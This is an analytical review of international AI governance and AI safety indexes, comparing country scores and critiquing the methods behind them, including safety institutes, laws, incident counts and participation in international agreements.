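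Other Chinese indexes put the United States first. The Fudan index gives it 77.5 points and China 71.4, although the center that publishes the index has backing from the central and Shanghai municipal governments, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state institute, compiles an AI innovation index with Peking University. The United States has led that index in all seven years, though its lead over China shrank from 22 points in 2023 to 18 in 2025, according to 刘 (2026), *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. Stanford's ranking for 2023, in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), shows a much wider gap between the two countries.

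| Index | United States | China | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index 2024 | 72.3 | 68.5 | AI governance, including AI development |
| Fudan's Global AI Governance Index, 2026 | 77.5 | 71.4 | Capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability |
| Global AI Innovation Index, 2026 | 78.44 | 60.49 | Infrastructure, resources, research, industry and international cooperation |
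| *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2023 ranking | 70.06 | 40.17 | AI activity, including research, the economy, education and policy |

The indexes use different scales, so scores cannot be compared between rows. But China and the United States take the first two places in all four indexes, and the gap between them is smallest in the two on governance. The evidence that China ranks near the top is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it ranks ahead of the United States.

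An index can rank the United States first without being neutral. Fudan's index is explicitly designed to match Chinese ideas about global AI governance, and it gives inclusiveness the same weight as capability. China scores 75.1 on inclusiveness and the United States 60.4, but the United States still ranks first overall because it scores 95.9 on capability.

All of these indexes give substantial credit for AI research, computing or investment. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index, which covers 80 countries, instead focuses on fundamental rights, democratic values and the rule of law, according to Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*. The AGILE Index accounts for political freedoms mainly through the World Bank's general governance ratings, which share one indicator with the UN's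 Human Development Index. That indicator is worth about 4% of the total score.

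## What do the reports find on safety, ethics and international cooperation?

The AGILE Index 2025 covers safety only briefly, mainly through incident counts and figures on research papers. Most of the team's safety findings are in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, which scores countries on six pillars.

| Pillar | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Governance environment | A UN agency's cybersecurity ratings, and AI incidents |
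| National institutions | Whether the country has an AI safety institute or something similar |
| Governance instruments | Safety-related laws, and technical or policy frameworks |
| Research | Papers and patents on AI safety |
| International participation | Involvement of governments, companies, academics and civil society |
| Existential safety | Preparation against AI risks that could threaten humanity's survival |

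The United States leads with 76.0 points, ahead of the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Scores then fall to 40.2 for the Netherlands in twelfth place and 27.9 for Argentina in thirteenth. The gap between those two is slightly larger than the gap between Argentina and Peru, which is last with 15.8.

Much of the gap comes from whether a country has a safety institute, a safety-related law and a safety framework. Sorting the countries by these three yes-or-no answers almost reproduces the top of the ranking.

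| What the country has | Countries | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Institute, law and framework | United States, United Kingdom, China, South Korea, Japan, Singapore | 65.1–76.0 |
| Institute, plus a law or a framework | Canada, France | 54.5–60.1 |
| Law and framework | Germany, Australia, Saudi Arabia | 43.9–49.4 |
| One of the three | Netherlands, Argentina, Russia, New Zealand, Malaysia, South Africa, Thailand | 22.9–40.2 |
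| None | The other 22 | 15.8–27.7 |

The team doesn't state how it weights the pillars. If the pillars count equally, as in the AGILE Index, and a "yes" earns full marks, an institute adds about 17 points to the total, and a law and a framework add about eight each.

Argentina would be last without the 17 points it gets for its "institute", the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security. The team's source for the unit is a government announcement about new tools against cybercrime, so the unit looks more like a police body that uses AI than one that tests whether AI is safe.

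The team concludes that developed countries are generally better prepared. This is true of the top twelve, where China is the only middle-income country, but further down, India, Turkey and Brazil all score higher than Sweden, Finland and Denmark.

### Safety laws and research

According to the *Global Index for AI Safety*, 17 countries have a safety-related law or framework and nine have both. The text lists New Zealand among the nine, probably by mistake for Singapore, since the appendix shows both a law and a framework for Singapore but no law for New Zealand.

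The team acknowledges that most of the laws are about cybersecurity and information security. China's entry is its Cybersecurity Law, Saudi Arabia's is its Anti-Cyber Crime Law, and the United States' is a Senate bill from 2015. Several other entries also have "bill" in their titles, including those of Japan, South Korea and South Africa.

The list leaves out the EU's AI Act, which had entered into force six months earlier. France and the Netherlands have no law in the table, and Germany's entry is a law on IT security. Leaving out the AI Act may partly explain why seven of the ten lowest-scoring countries are EU members. In July, the same team gave EU countries full marks for the act in the AGILE Index.

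China and the United States published more than half of the 40 countries' papers on AI safety, with 28.8% and 28.1% respectively. Safety papers made up 9.1% of Singapore's AI research, the highest share of the 40 countries. Of the 13 topics, alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, had the most papers, followed by privacy and data security. The control and safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had the fewest.

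### What has happened to the safety institutes?

Nine of the 40 countries had an AI safety institute or equivalent in February 2025, and two more have since decided to set one up. Australia announced its institute in November 2025 and expected it to start work in early 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Australian Government announced establishment of Australian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*). Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to establish one (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). The two countries ranked ninth and tenth in the safety index, and another 17 points would bring both to about Japan's level.

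The two oldest AI safety institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in early 2025, with a broader mandate that the OECD says covers both safety and security risks. It tests leading models before their release, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share them.

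The American institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, as reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence after an executive order of 29 September 2026, which, according to the US Department of Commerce, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch.

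The US center has changed more than its name suggests, but it would presumably still earn full marks on the safety index's yes-or-no question. As of November 2026, it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear political interference, while others think the connection could bring the center more influence and money.

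The institutes' international network has also changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from December 2025, lists the EU and nine countries as members, including the United States and Kenya but not China. The network still works on shared methods for testing advanced AI and has published a best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

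### Existential safety

Every country scored zero on government planning, which makes up 60% of the existential safety pillar. The *Global Index for AI Safety* gives no criteria for what would count as a plan, so it's unclear how close any government came. For example, the British institute's work on advanced AI earns credit under national institutions but not under government planning.

The other 40% comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 report card on AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. The index uses the report card's grades for "existential safety strategy", which covered six companies in three countries. The highest grade was Anthropic's D+. Countries with no graded company presumably scored nothing.

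These poor grades can still affect the ranking. Google DeepMind's D counts towards the United Kingdom's score, although an American company owns the laboratory. Assuming the usual grade-point scale and equally weighted pillars, a D adds about 1.6 points to a country's total, which is most of the United Kingdom's 1.9-point lead over China. The pillar on international participation, by contrast, gives the United Kingdom no credit for the safety commitments that Google and other companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

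The latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies.

| Company | Existential safety, 2024 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D- | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | D | C |
| Meta | F | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | F | D- |
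| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F |

OpenAI is the only one of the original six companies whose existential safety grade has changed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if they approached certain danger thresholds. They criticised Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud for leaving the matter entirely to government guidance, which the Future of Life Institute calls "complete passivity". If Zeng's team is right that no government has a plan, there is no such guidance for the two companies to follow.

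Zeng is one of the seven experts who awarded the 2026 grades. If his team uses them in a new edition of the safety index, its scores will depend partly on its chief author's judgements.

### Incidents

Using data from the OECD's monitor, the team counted 366 AI incidents worldwide in 2022, 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024 up to October. From 2019 to 2022, the count stayed at around 400 a year. The surge followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which also brought far more press coverage of AI. Because the monitor's cases come from the news, the increase reflects some mixture of more harm and more reporting.

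The AGILE Index 2025 reports that incidents grew by 104% from 2023 to 2024. This matches the totals above, so the figure apparently compares ten months of 2024 with all of 2023 and, if anything, understates the rise. Incidents grew by 80% in the United States and more than doubled elsewhere, so the American share fell from 31% to 27%.

The most common kinds of AI incident concern robustness and digital security (systems that fail or that attackers can exploit), human rights, and privacy and data governance. Incidents affecting human well-being, democracy or human autonomy are less common, but Zeng and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for these too because they often cause slower, more widespread harm.

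The *Global Index for AI Safety* also claims that about 74% of incidents from 2019 to 2024 were directly related to AI safety. The team got this figure by adding the incidents labelled "robustness and digital security" to those labelled "safety". But one incident can have several labels, and the categories in the team's chart add up to about 42,000, roughly three times the number of incidents. Any incident with both labels is counted twice, so the true share is probably lower.

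### Ethics

Zeng and colleagues match each of the 17 dimensions in the AGILE Index 2025 to at least one article of UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text that UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. They also match many of the dimensions to UNESCO's method for assessing how ready a country is to apply the Recommendation.

Some of the matches are close. Under Article 50, states should introduce impact assessments, and the index records whether they have. Articles 75 and 76 promote open data and good datasets, and the index counts influential open datasets and models.

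Other citations match their indicators only loosely. Under Article 83, states should encourage international cooperation to bridge technological divides, but the index cites it for counts of each country's papers, researchers, patents and large AI systems. A country can do well on those counts while widening the divide. According to Article 39, transparency allows public scrutiny and can foster trust, but the dimension that cites it gives points for favourable attitudes to AI, whether or not any public scrutiny has taken place. A high score is therefore not evidence that a country follows the Recommendation.

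The index measures a few ethical matters more directly, such as whether a national strategy deals with ethical risks and whether the government has issued AI principles. It also tracks the gender balance of AI researchers, which improved from 4 men for every woman in 2017 to 2.2 in 2025. Thailand, China, Indonesia and Singapore do best, while Germany and Japan are among those with large imbalances. However, the team infers gender from names, and Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet often don't reveal it, so the results for China and Singapore are less certain.

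### Legislation

As of March 2025, Zeng and colleagues found the following among the 40 countries:

| Instrument | Countries |
|---|---|
| National AI strategy | 40 |
| Comprehensive AI law, passed or in progress | 26 |
| Data protection law directly related to AI | 24 |
| Law on a specific field of AI | 11 |

The strategies differ in how far ahead they plan. Switzerland updates its digital strategy every year, France and Malaysia plan two to five years ahead, and Indonesia's strategy covers 25 years. Most of the laws on specific fields concern self-driving cars or generative AI. The United States, Italy and Norway began to regulate self-driving cars in 2017–2018, and China began to regulate generative AI in 2023.

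The count of 26 includes "14 countries in the European Union and Norway", and Zeng and colleagues say all of them are enforcing the EU's AI Act. This appears to be wrong for Norway, which is outside the EU and adopts EU market rules through the European Economic Area agreement. For the act to apply there, a joint decision must add it to the agreement, and Norway must then pass its own legislation. The Norwegian government did not put a draft law out for consultation until the end of June 2025, three months after the index's data cutoff. Under the index's rules, Norway should have received 0 instead of 100 for a comprehensive law, which would lower its total by about 1.2 points.

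It is also unclear whether the 14 includes Norway. The safety index's list of 40 countries has only 13 EU members, so the 14 must include Norway if the July report covers the same countries.

Several countries have changed their laws since March 2025. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and Japan's AI Promotion Act is also in force, so both countries would now score 100 points for a comprehensive law instead of 50. China added AI provisions to its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, so that law now fits the safety index's list better than it did when the team included it.

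The United States has so far relied on voluntary measures. ABC News reports that President Trump asked leading AI companies in September 2026 to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and that his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Zeng and colleagues had described the country as drafting new comprehensive legislation.

A central finding of the second Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 135 countries, is that laws are spreading faster than the means to enforce them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber.

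### Who takes part in international agreements?

Both reports measure cooperation by signatures and attendance. The AGILE Index 2025 counts nine items:

- UNESCO's Recommendation, the G20 AI Principles and the UN's Global Digital Compact
- the statements from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits
- two declarations on military AI, from the REAIM summits of 2023 and 2024
- the first meeting of the network of safety institutes

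A separate indicator covers membership of the international committee that writes technical standards for AI. Neither indicator measures what a country did after it signed or attended.

Only France, Japan and South Korea took part in all nine. The choice of items excluded most other countries, since only eight of the 40 attended the network's first meeting. Of those eight, Singapore is not in the G20, Australia joined neither military declaration, Canada missed the second, and the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement.

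The version of that statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) is about using AI in the public interest, narrowing digital divides and speeding up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea were among the signatories.

Zeng and colleagues also report that every country except the United States and Israel "signed" UNESCO's Recommendation. But UNESCO's member states adopted it collectively when those two countries were not members, so this item mostly shows which countries belonged to UNESCO at the time. Of the 40 countries, only Russia has stayed out of the Global Digital Compact. These two UN texts largely explain the finding that all 40 countries take part in global AI governance.

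The *Global Index for AI Safety* uses a different list of ten items, which leaves out the UN texts and includes initiatives by companies and researchers. It finds that Argentina, Denmark, Malaysia, Peru and Thailand took part in none of the ten. For ten countries, including Russia, Sweden and South Africa, the only entry is the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which is weak evidence of a country's policies because it is a single sentence that individuals signed.

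The choice of list also affects the comparison between the two leading countries. The United States took part in all ten items in the safety index and China in seven, but five of those seven were initiatives by companies or researchers. Of the nine items in the AGILE Index, the United States appears to have joined seven and China six. China benefits from the inclusion of the UNESCO and Paris texts, but it did not join the Seoul statement, the second military declaration or the network.

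Research cooperation also looks limited. Only 14.7% of the papers on AI governance had authors from more than one of the 40 countries, and six countries (China, the United States, Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia) account for about 70% of those. Zeng and colleagues conclude from this that researchers should collaborate more, but they give no figure for AI research as a whole, so it's hard to tell whether 14.7% is unusually low. Their method of inferring an author's country from that author's collaborators could also make some international papers look domestic.

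### What do the reports recommend?

The July report has no separate list of recommendations, but both reports contain calls for action among their findings.

| Call | Where it appears | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| Widen participation in international AI safety cooperation | Safety index | Not stated |
| Share experience and coordinate resources | Safety index | Countries in general |
| Strengthen governance systems, policy support and global collaboration | Safety index | Developing and emerging economies |
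| Collaborate more on AI governance research | AGILE Index 2025 | Not stated |
| Become better prepared for AI governance | AGILE Index 2025 | "Countries left behind" |
| Plan for long-term harm as well as immediate risks | AGILE Index 2025 | Not stated |

None of these calls has a deadline, a budget or a measurable target. The calls concerning poorer countries are mostly for those countries to do more themselves. The safety index's appeal to share experience and resources is the closest to a request for outside help, but it doesn't specify which countries should provide what.

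The data would support more specific advice. For instance, the team could have asked the five countries that belong to none of its ten listed initiatives to join a particular one, or explained what a government plan for existential safety should contain. That explanation would be especially useful, since no country has scored a point for having such a plan.
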